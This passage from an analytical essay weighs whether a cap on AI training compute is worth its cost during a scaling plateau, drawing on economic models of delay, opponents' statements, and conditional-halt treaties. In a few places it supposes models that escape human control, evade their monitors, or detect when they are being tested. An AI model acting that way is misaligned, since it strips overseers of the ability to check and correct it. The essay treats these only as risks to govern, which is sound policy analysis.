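Flat returns would not remove most of that loss, because customers lose service from a shortage of chips rather than of better models. Customers would instead gain if the freed chips went to them. Gan's lab normally gives customers 45% of its compute, and the value of the service rises with the square root of the compute behind it. A pause that gave customers all of the compute would therefore make the service about 49% more valuable at first. During rapid progress, customers would gradually lose that advantage as they missed out on better models, but in a plateau they would keep much more of it.

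### How economists price delay

Economic models of AI risk are mostly about whether, or how fast, to use a transformative technology at all, so the benefit in them is closer to the technology's total value. Applying them to a compute cap requires counting only the benefit that larger AI models would add to existing ones.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, assumes that AI raises consumption but may cause human extinction. In the simpler of two models, it is worth using AI for longer as long as

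δ · v < g

Here δ is the annual risk of extinction, g is the growth in consumption that AI brings, and v is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. In the United States v is about 6, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000. If AI brings growth of 10% a year at a risk of 1%, the left side is 6%, which is less than the growth rate, so continuing AI development is worthwhile. At a risk of 2%, the left side is 12%, which is more than the growth rate, so the best choice is to stop at once.

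People value their lives more as they get richer, so v rises and eventually makes stopping the better choice. How soon depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, society runs AI for 40 years, accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction and becomes 55 times richer. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, where well-being has an upper limit however much people consume, society stops after 4.5 years, with a 4% risk of extinction and 57% higher consumption.

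In Jones's second model, the extinction risk occurs once, when AI is adopted. With the same risk aversion, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9% to raise growth from 2% to 10%. If AI also halves the death rate, the threshold rises to 29%, because longer lives offset the risk of death directly. Flat returns would shrink both benefits. With Jones's other numbers unchanged, raising growth from 2% to 2.1% justifies a risk of only about 0.2%, and larger models that add neither growth nor longer lives justify no risk.

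Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns gradually whether a new technology will cause a disaster, and that some industries cannot abandon the technology if it does. Under these assumptions, society does best by adopting the technology slowly, starting where the potential damage is smallest. In their example, there is a 20% chance of disaster, damages are one to five times an industry's output, and the old technology grows by 2% a year. The best path reaches full adoption in about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and in almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

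Faster growth from a new technology can justify adopting it more slowly, for two reasons. The potential damage grows with what the technology can do, and rapid growth puts so much of the benefit in the distant future that a short delay sacrifices little by comparison. When damages are small relative to output, faster growth favours faster adoption instead.

Nearly flat returns also produce a long wait, but here it is because there is so little to gain that even a small remaining chance of disaster is a reason to hold off. If the new technology grows by only 2.1% a year and the other numbers stay the same, then under Acemoglu and Lensman's formula the first industries adopt it after about 40 years and the last after about 65. However, the formula describes a delay in using a technology, whereas a cap on training runs would leave firms free to use existing models.

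Bostrom reaches much more impatient conclusions by considering only people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day. The simplest calculation assumes that superintelligence would raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. Launching it immediately would then lengthen the average life unless the risk of killing everyone exceeded 97%. When waiting makes AI safer, the best delay is

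t* = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the initial risk of catastrophe, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch. If the logarithm is negative, the best delay is zero. Most of the optimal delays are short, and Bostrom tends to favour moving quickly to very capable AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

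This result depends on the huge gain in lifespan. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a delay of about eight months. If AI raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 41, the same formula would give about 36 years. As the gain approaches zero, the best delay grows without limit. Someone who expects a plateau therefore cannot use Bostrom's argument to show that forbidding larger runs would lead to many deaths, unless those runs have some chance of producing the medical breakthroughs that the calculation assumes.

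These versions of the Jones and Bostrom calculations reduce the benefit of AI but leave the danger unchanged. If a larger model adds neither benefit nor danger, forbidding it wouldn't affect economic growth or lifespans, and the cost of inspections and the loss of information would be reasons not to forbid it.

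## Claiming that scaling has stalled and that limits would cost a fortune

Several prominent opponents of AI regulation have said that progress was stalling or that superintelligence was hype, while also warning that regulation would be ruinous. The claims of a stall are out of date, but the combination still matters for premise 2. People who think larger models have little left to offer should see little harm in forbidding them, so either these opponents are contradicting themselves or they expect limits to do damage that premise 2 leaves out.

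### Three pairs of statements

Marc Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on 16 October 2023, he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called the resulting deaths "a form of murder" (Andreessen, 2023). On a podcast released on 5 November 2024, he said that OpenAI had been far ahead two years earlier, but that six models were now level and "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". The Observer's report of the podcast, which Climateer Investing (2024) reposted, adds that a16z had earmarked $2.25 billion that year for AI applications and infrastructure.

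The manifesto predicted an "intelligence takeoff", and Andreessen may simply have changed his mind in the year between it and the ceiling remark. His firm, a16z, issued a warning closer to that remark in mid-2024, when it published an open letter saying that SB 1047, a California bill, would stifle open-source AI and discourage investment (Fortune, 2024). By January 2026 Andreessen had dropped the ceiling claim, and a16z's *Marc Andreessen's 2026 Outlook* lists "fast capability gains" among the subjects he discussed.

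David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, posted on X on 9 August 2025 that the "Doomer narratives were wrong" and that predictions of mass job loss were "as overhyped as AGI itself" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the board). Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) covers the post, and Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces it in full. At Davos on 21 January 2026, Sacks said that with 1,200 different state laws on AI, "we could lose the AI race". *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (Bove, 2026) reports that he also objected to Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on building data centres. This pair of claims is the weakest of the three because the August post, while denying that one model would improve itself and leave the rest behind, also described "strong improvement"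 across the leading companies.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and until recently Meta's chief AI scientist, made both claims in evidence to a British parliamentary group in late January 2026. *AI Strategy After the LLM Boom* (CFA Institute, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI was still "very far from the kind of intelligence we see in animals or humans" and telling the group, "Do not regulate research and development." *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* (Hetzner, 2024) reproduces a July 2024 post in which LeCun wrote that SB 1047 would "essentially kill open source AI".

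None of these warnings was about a cap on training runs. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed, would have required developers to write safety protocols, be able to shut a model down and accept liability for some harms. Sacks attacked a patchwork of state laws and a halt to construction. The manifesto comes closest, because it condemns any slowdown. None of the three said both that larger training runs yield little and that forbidding them would give up a fortune, which would be a flat contradiction.

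People can doubt scaling and still support regulation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus coined the phrase "deep learning is hitting a wall" in March 2022, according to The Obsolete Newsletter. In *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, he supported SB 1047 and complained that it was too narrow and its standard of care too weak.

### Banning what does not exist

*The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion with the subtitle "You can't ban something that doesn't exist," is Jerry Kaplan's reply to Miotti's call for a treaty against superintelligence. Kaplan teaches at Stanford and is not Anthropic's Jared Kaplan. He argues that runaway self-improvement is impossible because nearly every process reaches a point where it can't be improved further. A programmer can cut a browser's loading time from ten seconds to one and then to a tenth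 of a second, but never below zero. Yet he also warns that hampering AI might block "precisely the tools we need" against pandemics, asteroids and climate change.

Taken literally, the subtitle is wrong. Many countries outlawed human reproductive cloning before anyone had done it. A ban on something impossible would also be very cheap, provided it affected nothing else.

Jerry Kaplan's main objection to a ban on superintelligence is that it would also affect much other AI work. He argues that no test can distinguish a superintelligent system from existing ones, or research that leads to superintelligence from research that does not, so the only effective ban would stop all related research and withdraw today's leading models. The loss would then be close to the total value of AI, rather than the marginal value of the next model.

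This is a good argument against a ban defined by the word "superintelligence". It is much weaker against a compute cap, because developers can count FLOP before a run begins. A cap is easy to define, but it forbids harmless runs and misses dangerous small ones.

The essay also criticises Miotti's plan to watch for large data centres by satellite. A data centre might serve video calls or online shopping, and Jerry Kaplan compares treating every large one as an attempt at superintelligence to assuming that every speedboat off South America carries drugs. This is an argument against enforcing a limit from satellite images alone, but it is weaker where inspectors can go inside and check what the chips are doing, as the draft treaty described earlier would allow.

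### Where else the loss could lie

According to the essay, much of AI's present value comes from models that already exist. Stanford researchers in fields from physics to history told Jerry Kaplan that AI was transforming their work, which the essay attributes to "merely the current early wave of AI systems". At the VivaTech conference in 2026, LeCun similarly compared language models to the printing press as a way of spreading knowledge, though he said there was "simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through them. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he called people who would block language models "medieval obscurantist".

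Someone can therefore expect nothing from larger models and still expect heavy losses from a hardware cap, a halt to data centre construction or strict rules on releasing models. LeCun feared losses of this kind from SB 1047. The Nation (2024) quotes the prediction that without open-source AI, "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die." But a cap on training runs wouldn't affect existing models, and Sacks's August post even suggests that many customers would hardly notice the cap, since it puts open models at 80–90% of the leading models' capability for 10–20% of the cost. This defence also doesn't help the manifesto, because the losses it describes are the deaths of people whom an AI "prevented from existing" would have saved.

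The value might instead lie in new methods. LeCun left Meta and now works on world models, which learn to predict the consequences of actions instead of the next word. If world models are the route to better AI, the costly limits are a pause on all more capable models and a ban on research. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a worldwide halt, want to restrict research. In *Why a research ban?*, on the book's website, they call work on more efficient algorithms "a lethal poison for humanity". A compute cap would harm LeCun's programme only if world models needed larger training runs than the cap allowed, and nobody yet knows how much compute they will need.

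This defence also weakens LeCun's dismissal of the danger. If language models cannot reach human-level intelligence but a new method can, the new method would carry the risk. A safety researcher who shares LeCun's doubts about language models made a similar point in a comment on Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, which argues that nobody has explained how superintelligence would come about. The researcher replied that the brain runs on algorithms that people could discover, and that 20 years is ample time for several new approaches to AI.

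Opponents might also expect the plateau to end. Sacks allowed for this in August 2025, writing that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". That possibility is a reason to avoid caps that are permanent or hard to repeal. It is a weak reason to oppose a limit that expires after two years unless governments renew it, and almost no reason to oppose a conditional halt.

Fear of losing to China is a separate concern. In August 2026, after leaving his White House post, Sacks said that a federal AI regulator would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints". A treaty that binds both countries equally would not create that handicap, though China could still cheat.

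Some objections don't depend on the value of larger models. In his August 2025 post, Sacks called "a marriage of corporate and state power" the most likely AI dystopia, and a year later he said AI was "too powerful to centralize". LeCun told the British group that regulating research leads to "regulatory capture by big tech", meaning rules that protect the largest companies from competition. The newsletter Hyperdimensional objected to SB 1047 on grounds of precedent, arguing that a comparable law early in the history of computing would have made the industry worse today in ways nobody could have listed beforehand. It allowed that AI might be different enough to justify the trade-off.

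These objections are stronger the more people a limit would put under supervision. A general hardware cap needs inspectors in many data centres, including those of firms that train no models. A high ceiling on single training runs would directly bind perhaps a dozen companies, and a company's voluntary pause needs no new government power. Amodei replied to the charge of regulatory capture that Anthropic favours rules that exempt companies with low revenue or low training costs. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. Neither reply deals with surveillance. Yudkowsky and Soares do so in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, where they argue that a ban today need not be invasive because advanced AI still needs huge numbers of specialised chips, though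 they share Miotti's worry that this may not last.

Anyone whose real worry is state power will not be won over by evidence that larger runs yield little.

Finally, an opponent may think a particular rule is badly designed. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* quotes Andrew Ng, an AI entrepreneur, who said SB 1047 made the mistake of "regulating AI technology instead of AI applications". LeCun likewise accepts regulation wherever deployed AI may seriously affect people's rights, and Jerry Kaplan wants independent experts to test and approve the more powerful systems. Ng's principle would rule out every compute cap, since a cap applies before a model has any application. Sacks's complaint about 1,200 state laws still leaves room for a national cap, because a single threshold would avoid the patchwork of state rules.

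### The same test for advocates of limits

Advocates can face the same charge in reverse. A model powerful enough to endanger everyone should also be very useful, so it may seem odd to say that we would lose little by giving it up.

*Can a technology really be stopped?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that nobody can use the benefits of superintelligence if it kills everyone. So a very capable model can still have negative value once the danger is included. Suppose a larger model would bring $100 billion in benefits if all went well but had a 1% chance of causing a disaster that cost $20 trillion. Forbidding it would give up $99 billion in expected benefits and avoid $200 billion in expected harm. If the chance of disaster were 0.1%, forbidding it would give up about $100 billion to avoid $20 billion.

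With these numbers, the limit forgoes a fortune but may still be well worth it, so both sides can be right about what they emphasise. They disagree about the probability of disaster, and the advocate's position does not depend on a plateau.

The argument is weaker for models that would be better than today's but not yet lethal. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a halt would forgo them, but write that "society is mostly not clamoring for those developments". They would exempt medical AI if it had proper oversight and did not become too general. Events in 2026 make the claim about demand hard to believe. Kahn reports that Anthropic's annual revenue rate reached $65 billion in August, more than seven times the figure at the end of 2025. The British government was also studying the economic damage that losing access to the leading American models would cause, after Washington briefly restricted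 foreign access to one of them in June. Another commenter on Newport's essay rightly noted that a ban on stronger language models, unlike a ban on superintelligence, would take away something people are close to having.

An advocate can also say without contradiction that a larger model would be very profitable but add little for society. Suppose two companies have equally good chatbots, and one spends $1 billion on a larger run. The slightly better model takes $5 billion in revenue from the rival but is worth only $500 million more to users. Leaving aside the cost of serving its new customers, the company gains $4 billion, while society spends $1 billion for a $500 million benefit. This is most likely in a plateau, when rival models are nearly equal and small improvements can win over many customers.

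Harm to outsiders widens the gap between what developers earn and what society gains. A commentary on SB 1047 by LawAI, a legal research organisation, argues that when developers do not have to pay for the harm they cause, they tend to produce innovations with less net social value. Miotti similarly argues that executives are promising governments "sky-high profitability" from a technology that no country has an interest in building.

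The best counterargument comes from Andreessen's manifesto, which cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that creators of new technology capture only about 2% of its economic value and the rest goes to everyone else. At that rate, $5 billion of revenue would imply $250 billion of value. But Nordhaus's figure is an average for innovation across the economy, so it is weak evidence about a single model that earns its revenue mostly at a rival's expense or one that might cause a disaster.

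Advocates of limits contradict themselves if they use one forecast for benefits and another for dangers. Suppose an advocate says that banning the next training run costs nothing because the run will almost certainly add nothing, but also that there is a 1% chance of a leap to superintelligence. If half of such leaps would end well and be worth $10 trillion, the ban gives up an expected benefit of $50 billion. If the other half would do $20 trillion of harm, the ban prevents an expected $100 billion of harm and is still justified. Opponents who count the possible end of the plateau as a reason to keep training must also count the dangers of more capable models.

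## Whether a cheap limit buys any safety

If larger training runs add no capability, forbidding them gives up no benefits, but it also makes no one safer, because the forbidden models would be no more dangerous than the ones people already use. This symmetry objection applies to step 5 of the argument for a cap, the claim that a plateau is a good time to agree on a limit.

### Two differences near zero

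Let V₀ be the yearly value of AI without a cap and V₁ its value with one. Let D₀ and D₁ be the expected yearly harm in the same two cases, and M the yearly cost of inspections. The net benefit of the cap is

N = (D₀ − D₁) − (V₀ − V₁) − M

The first bracket is the harm the cap prevents, and the second is the value lost because of it. In a complete plateau both are about zero, so N is about −M, which means society pays for inspectors and gets almost nothing in return.

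A partial plateau is less extreme. Suppose that during rapid scaling, the forbidden runs would add $100 billion of value and $200 billion of expected harm a year, and inspections cost $2 billion a year. The cap is then worth $98 billion a year. If a plateau cuts the gain in capability to a twentieth, and value and harm shrink with it while inspections cost the same, the cap is worth only $3 billion a year. At a hundredth, it loses $1 billion. A plateau also doesn't make a cap worthwhile if it was already a net loss. If the same runs would have added only $50 billion of harm, the cap loses $52 billion a year during rapid scaling and still loses $4.5 billion when the gain falls to a twentieth.

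The objection assumes that harm rises as smoothly as value does, and that the plateau is real and will last. Advocates of a cap can dispute each assumption, but doing so doesn't always help their case.

### When danger rises in a jump

Suppose a larger training run would raise a model's capability from 100 to 101 on some scale, and the improvement is worth an extra $5 billion to customers. If models can escape human control at 100.5 or above, that small step could be disastrous. Value might well rise more smoothly than danger, because value is added up over millions of uses, while danger may depend on one thing, such as whether a model can evade the system that monitors it.

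*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, gives a more concrete reason to expect a jump. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which is easy to copy, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy has been deleted. Once a dangerous model exists, governments therefore have to watch small clusters as well as large data centres. The damage is hard to undo, whereas people still get a useful product if it is delayed by two years.

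The evidence from actual models is less favourable to this view, because value has jumped too. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that transformative abilities in both cybersecurity and mathematics began to emerge once OpenAI's pretraining loss fell below 0.8. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki says he does not know which abilities will appear between 0.70 and 0.68. OpenAI's November model, at 0.732, is about two and a half months from that range at this year's rate of improvement. If loss stopped falling, pretraining alone would not take models there, and the world would miss any unexpected abilities, both good and bad.

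Economists have a standard result about controlling an activity that has a danger point. Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), compared two ways for a regulator to limit something like pollution without knowing exactly what restraint will cost. A quota fixes the amount and leaves the cost uncertain. A tax fixes the price of each unit and leaves the amount uncertain. For AI, the quota would be a compute cap and the tax a charge on training compute. To a close approximation, the advantage of the tax is

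Δ = σ² · (C″ + B″) / (2C″²)

Here σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about the cost of an extra unit of restraint, C″ measures how fast that cost rises, and B″, which is negative, measures how fast the benefit of an extra unit falls. The quota is better when Δ is negative, that is, when the benefit curve bends more sharply than the cost curve. If σ² and C″ both equal 1, a gentle bend in the benefit curve (B″ = −0.2) gives Δ = 0.4, which favours the tax, while a sharp bend (B″ = −5) gives Δ = −2, which favours the quota. Weitzman's extreme case is a benefit curve that is "almost kinked", where the regulator can't risk missing the target even slightly.

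The difference between a tax on training compute and a cap matters most when a plateau ends. Suppose a government charges developers $20 billion for each tenfold increase in training compute. During the plateau, the increase would earn a developer only $5 billion, so no developer pays and the tax works just like a cap. If a new method makes the increase worth $100 billion, developers will pay the tax and train anyway, but a cap would still stop them.

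Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, writing in the *American Law and Economics Review*, object that this argument for quotas works only if the government has to keep one fixed tax rate even though harm is not proportional to the activity. A tax that rose with the harm, or that the government could adjust as it learned more, would do better than a quota. Weitzman had considered such tax schedules but thought them too expensive to draw up and too hard to understand. A schedule for AI would be even harder to draw up, since nobody can say how much harm goes with each level of compute.

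Weitzman's result is about how to limit an activity, not whether to limit it. It counters the symmetry objection only if there is a threshold and the forbidden runs are likely to cross it.

An unknown threshold helps much less. Pizer (2003), in *Climate Change Catastrophes*, studied this with a model of the world economy and climate. Three degrees of warming costs 1.3% of output in both versions of the model, but six degrees costs 4.9% in the mild version and 45.4% in the catastrophic one. If nobody knows at what temperature damage starts to rise steeply, averaging over the possibilities makes expected damage rise smoothly again.

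Suppose a dangerous threshold lies somewhere in the next 20 points of AI capability, with every position equally likely. A run that adds one point has a 5% chance of crossing it, and a run that adds a tenth of a point has a 0.5% chance. Expected harm is again proportional to the gain in capability, which is the premise of the symmetry objection.

Pizer also found that the best quota never improved on the best tax by more than 10%, even when the threshold's location was known. Both avoided most of the catastrophe, and neither controlled temperature directly, because the links from emissions to warming are uncertain. A compute cap has a similar weakness, since it doesn't directly control capability or harm. The draft treaty described earlier, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, acknowledges that limiting what trained models can do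 would be preferable, and uses compute as a stand-in. A possible threshold is therefore a better argument for having some limit than for making that limit a cap.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and argues that slowing from 90 to 50 km/h is not enough and the driver has to stop. This argument is strong while AI is advancing, but in a plateau progress is very slow, and most of the danger comes from the chance that it will speed up again.

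### Insurance against the end of a plateau

A plateau might be an illusion, or a new method might make large runs productive again. In either case, a cap would forgo substantial benefits as well as prevent substantial harm. Uncertainty about the plateau therefore favours a cap only if the runs it blocks would do more expected harm than good.

Suppose they would. A cap costs $6 billion a year during a plateau, as in the earlier low-value case. There is a 10% chance that the plateau ends. The cap then costs $120 billion, but it lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 5 percentage points, which is worth $500 billion. Treating all of this as a single year, the expected result is

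0.9 × (−6) + 0.1 × (500 − 120) = 32.6

or a gain of about $33 billion. The cap loses money nine times out of ten and is still worth having, like fire insurance.

The numbers are invented, and the 5 points in particular are not based on any measurement. They are meant to show which assumptions the result depends on.

| Change to the example | Expected result |
|---|---|
| None | Gain of $33 billion |
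| An even chance that governments repeal the cap when the plateau ends | Gain of $14 billion |
| Governments are certain to repeal it | Loss of $5 billion |
| The new method works below the cap, so the cap neither costs more nor protects | Loss of $6 billion |
| The cap blocks valuable large runs, but the danger comes from small ones | Loss of $17 billion |
| The chance that the plateau ends is 1% | Loss of $2 billion |
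| The cap lowers the chance of disaster by 1 point | Loss of $7 billion |

With the other numbers unchanged, the cap breaks even at about a 14% chance that it still binds, and still works, when the plateau ends. But a cap that is sure to disappear at that point would be gone when it is needed.

If premise 4 of the economic argument is right and parties accept limits more readily when limits cost less, they should also abandon limits more readily when the cost rises, and here it rises twentyfold. An advocate who relies on premise 4 to get a cap adopted therefore needs some other reason to think it will last, such as greater fear, habit, or the difficulty of changing a treaty.

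An expiry date on the cap would reassure people who worry about permanent restrictions, but it would also make the cap less reliable protection, because the cap would lapse if governments merely failed to agree on renewing it. Conditions for relaxing the cap, written in advance, would be more durable. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* proposes and grades several such conditions. It also discusses arrangements in which states jointly hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could stop development by withholding its key.

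Chips could enforce part of the cap. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes devices that would let a state prove how much compute went into a model, or would stop a training run at a set limit. These devices would make it harder to break the cap secretly, but they wouldn't stop governments from raising it if they all agreed to. The devices are also not ready. Barnett writes that methods for monitoring chips still have to get past the prototype stage and withstand attack by a state.

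### A halt that waits for a danger sign

A conditional halt also guards against the end of a plateau, and it is less burdensome in the meantime because it forbids nothing until the danger sign appears. The fullest version is the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Barten outlined in TIME in 2024. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) turned the outline into a list of provisions in *International Agreements on AI Safety*.

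The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose starts with a compute threshold, above which developers could still train models under supervision. Other proposals set such thresholds between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP. This treaty would leave the figure to public AI safety institutes, which could revise it and add other measures. The institutes would test models during training, at intervals they approve, with some access to the models' inner workings. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, member states would have to ensure that development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models.

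The trigger is the weakest part. Barten's original example was a 0.002% yearly risk of losing control, which the op-ed gives as the safety threshold for nuclear reactors. Reactor engineers can estimate such a risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable data for AI. Even if a harmless trial were possible, it would take about 150,000 model-years without an accident to show with 95% confidence that the yearly risk was below 0.002%. In practice, the institutes would have to judge a developer's safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable.

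That makes the burden of proof important, and the provisions are ambiguous about it. One sentence requires the institutes to "be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, while the next calls for a pause if they determine that it does. Only the first wording would stop a model that has not been shown to be either safe or dangerous, and many models would be in that position. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that the science of evaluation is immature. They cite the researcher Luca Righetti's point that failing a test for a dangerous ability is decent evidence that a model is safe, but passing it does not prove that the model is dangerous. A model may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon.

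Anthropic ran into this problem with its September 2023 policy, which tied stricter safeguards to stated levels of capability. Its announcement of the policy's third version (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which models had clearly approached a level but might not have crossed it. Models passed most of the quick tests on biological weapons, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. A large laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

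If models changed little from year to year during a plateau, institutes could finish slow trials before the results were out of date, and could compare their methods on the same systems. But the trigger would have to work when progress resumed, and institutes would then lose these advantages.

Using pretraining loss as the danger sign instead brings other problems. Loss is easy to state as a number, but it misses gains from reinforcement learning, such as o3's over GPT-4o. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) reports Kaplan's point that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model. Developers could also easily make their loss look worse than it is. In a plateau like that of 2024 and 2025, when loss stayed flat while capability rose, a trigger based on loss alone might never go off. Kaplan would add measures of overall capability after training, the ability to evade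 monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Even with a well-chosen trigger, detection could fail, and it may be least reliable when the danger is close. Barnett thinks there may be no reliable indicators before a point of no return, and that people may recognise a threshold only after passing it. Pachocki expects that as loss falls further, today's main methods of checking a model's alignment will get worse and models will detect tests more often.

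The parties also have to keep their promise. Anthropic kept one that was moderately burdensome when it switched on its stricter safeguards in May 2025 for models that might have crossed the relevant level, and it calls the burden reasonable. It did not keep a more burdensome promise. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy included a commitment to pause development. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped it, and that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic made the change before its models reached the higher levels at which the commitment would have mattered most.

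A treaty would remove much of that excuse, because competitors would have to stop as well. But developers would still be tempted to reinterpret an ambiguous test result when stopping would cost $120 billion.

A conditional halt still has a small standing cost. Scholefield and colleagues would require audits of developers' security and management, identity checks on customers of cloud computing firms, reports on chip sales, and routine inspections, whether or not the danger sign ever appears. Suppose these measures cost $1 billion a year, and a halt, once triggered, has the same costs and benefits as the cap in the insurance example. Compared with a permanent cap, the halt saves $4.4 billion in expected standing costs. The permanent cap is then the better insurance only if it is at least 12 percentage points more likely than the halt to be working when the plateau ends.

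A compute cap that already binds may well have an advantage over a conditional halt, because it does not depend on anyone noticing the danger and stays in place unless officials act to remove it. A conditional halt takes effect only if officials act to impose it, but it can respond to a dangerous model that needed little compute, provided someone tests it. Governments could combine the two, with a high cap as a backstop for runs that evaluators misjudge.

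### What the extra time is for

Delaying a dangerous model does not make it safe. If a limit holds, people still have to use the time it gains.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking. Studying them to solve alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

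If that is right, the level of capability at which progress flattens matters more than the flattening itself. A plateau at the level of late 2026 would give alignment researchers both time and good models to study, while one at the level of 2023 would have given them plenty of time but poor models to study. They would get these benefits without a cap, because the frontier would stay roughly still anyway. A cap would add research time only after the plateau would have ended. For example, if two years of an effective cap followed a three-year plateau, researchers would have five years, only two of them due to the cap.

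Researchers disagree about whether two years are enough. Lifland argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and that AI research should pause as soon as possible. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Part of their disagreement is about how quickly safety research reduces risk. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and research halves it every year, it falls to 5% after two years. If research removes only a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the risk is still 16% after two years and 7% after ten. Nobody has good evidence for either rate, and a plateau could lower the rate over time as researchers run out of things to learn from similar models.

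Amodei's point about 2023 also applies to only one way of using time. Governments don't need capable models to work out who owns which chips, train inspectors or negotiate access to data centres. In 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* still described the means of enacting a pause as underdeveloped. Delay makes some of this work harder. Barnett says losing the ability to track existing chips would be difficult to reverse, and recommends registering large stocks now, putting location-tracking in new chips and keeping chip production concentrated among a few producers.

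These steps stop short of a halt, and Barnett describes their cost at present as relatively small. That seems fair for registers and research on monitoring. It is more doubtful for the proposal to limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and steer those buyers towards cloud services. That proposal would raise some of the objections about surveillance and centralised power even if nobody imposed a cap.

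So Amodei could be right that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little, but governments would still have gained from starting work on inspections that year, which they could have done without stopping any training runs. Companies have since begun some of this work themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to publish how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its compute, with outside evaluators monitoring the figures. The compute figures could give early warning that a plateau was ending, because a developer that suddenly moved chips from experiments to a much larger training run would probably have found a reason to expect better returns.

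Building a working inspection system also takes longer than declaring a halt. If it takes three years, and the first clear danger sign comes one year before a dangerous model, governments have to start two years before that sign to finish in time.

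## What a compute limit does to algorithmic progress

A cap on training compute may also change how quickly researchers find better methods, and critics of caps disagree about the direction. Some expect a cap to leave researchers with too few chips for experiments, so that they miss methods they would otherwise have found. Premise 2 leaves out this loss. Others expect a cap to move talented people from building larger models to improving algorithms, until small training runs can produce the capabilities the cap was supposed to prevent.

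### What better algorithms can do in a plateau

The simplest model of algorithmic progress puts effective compute into the scaling law in place of training compute. If A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and B is a constant, the law becomes

L = L∞ + B · (A · C)^(−α)

A training method that is ten times as efficient lowers loss as much as a tenfold larger run. If that larger run would barely lower loss, so would the better method. Developers would still want the method because it trains the same model for a tenth of the price, and so would anyone who previously couldn't afford such a model.

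Algorithms of this kind can make up for compute lost to a cap, but they can't restore returns that have flattened. Suppose returns flatten at 10²⁶ FLOP and a treaty caps runs at 10²⁴, where more compute would still improve models. If efficiency triples every year, a run at the cap will have the effective compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP run after a little over four years. After that, further efficiency gains will add as little as more compute would. Tripling is a common estimate, but Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions behind such figures could change them by close to a factor of ten.

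Escaping the plateau takes a method that changes the scaling curve. The method might have a larger exponent or a lower floor, or, like reinforcement learning, it might improve something that pretraining loss does not measure. Suppose an old method has an exponent of 0.05, a new one has an exponent of 0.06, and the two perform equally well in a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP. At 10²¹ FLOP, the new method matches an old-method run that uses ten times as much compute. At 10²⁶ FLOP, it matches one that uses a hundred times as much. A researcher who tested both only at 10¹⁶ FLOP would see no difference.

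Researchers call such methods scale-dependent. They complicate the plateau argument because they could make large runs worthwhile again, and a cap forbids the runs in which they would help most.

### How much compute a new idea needs

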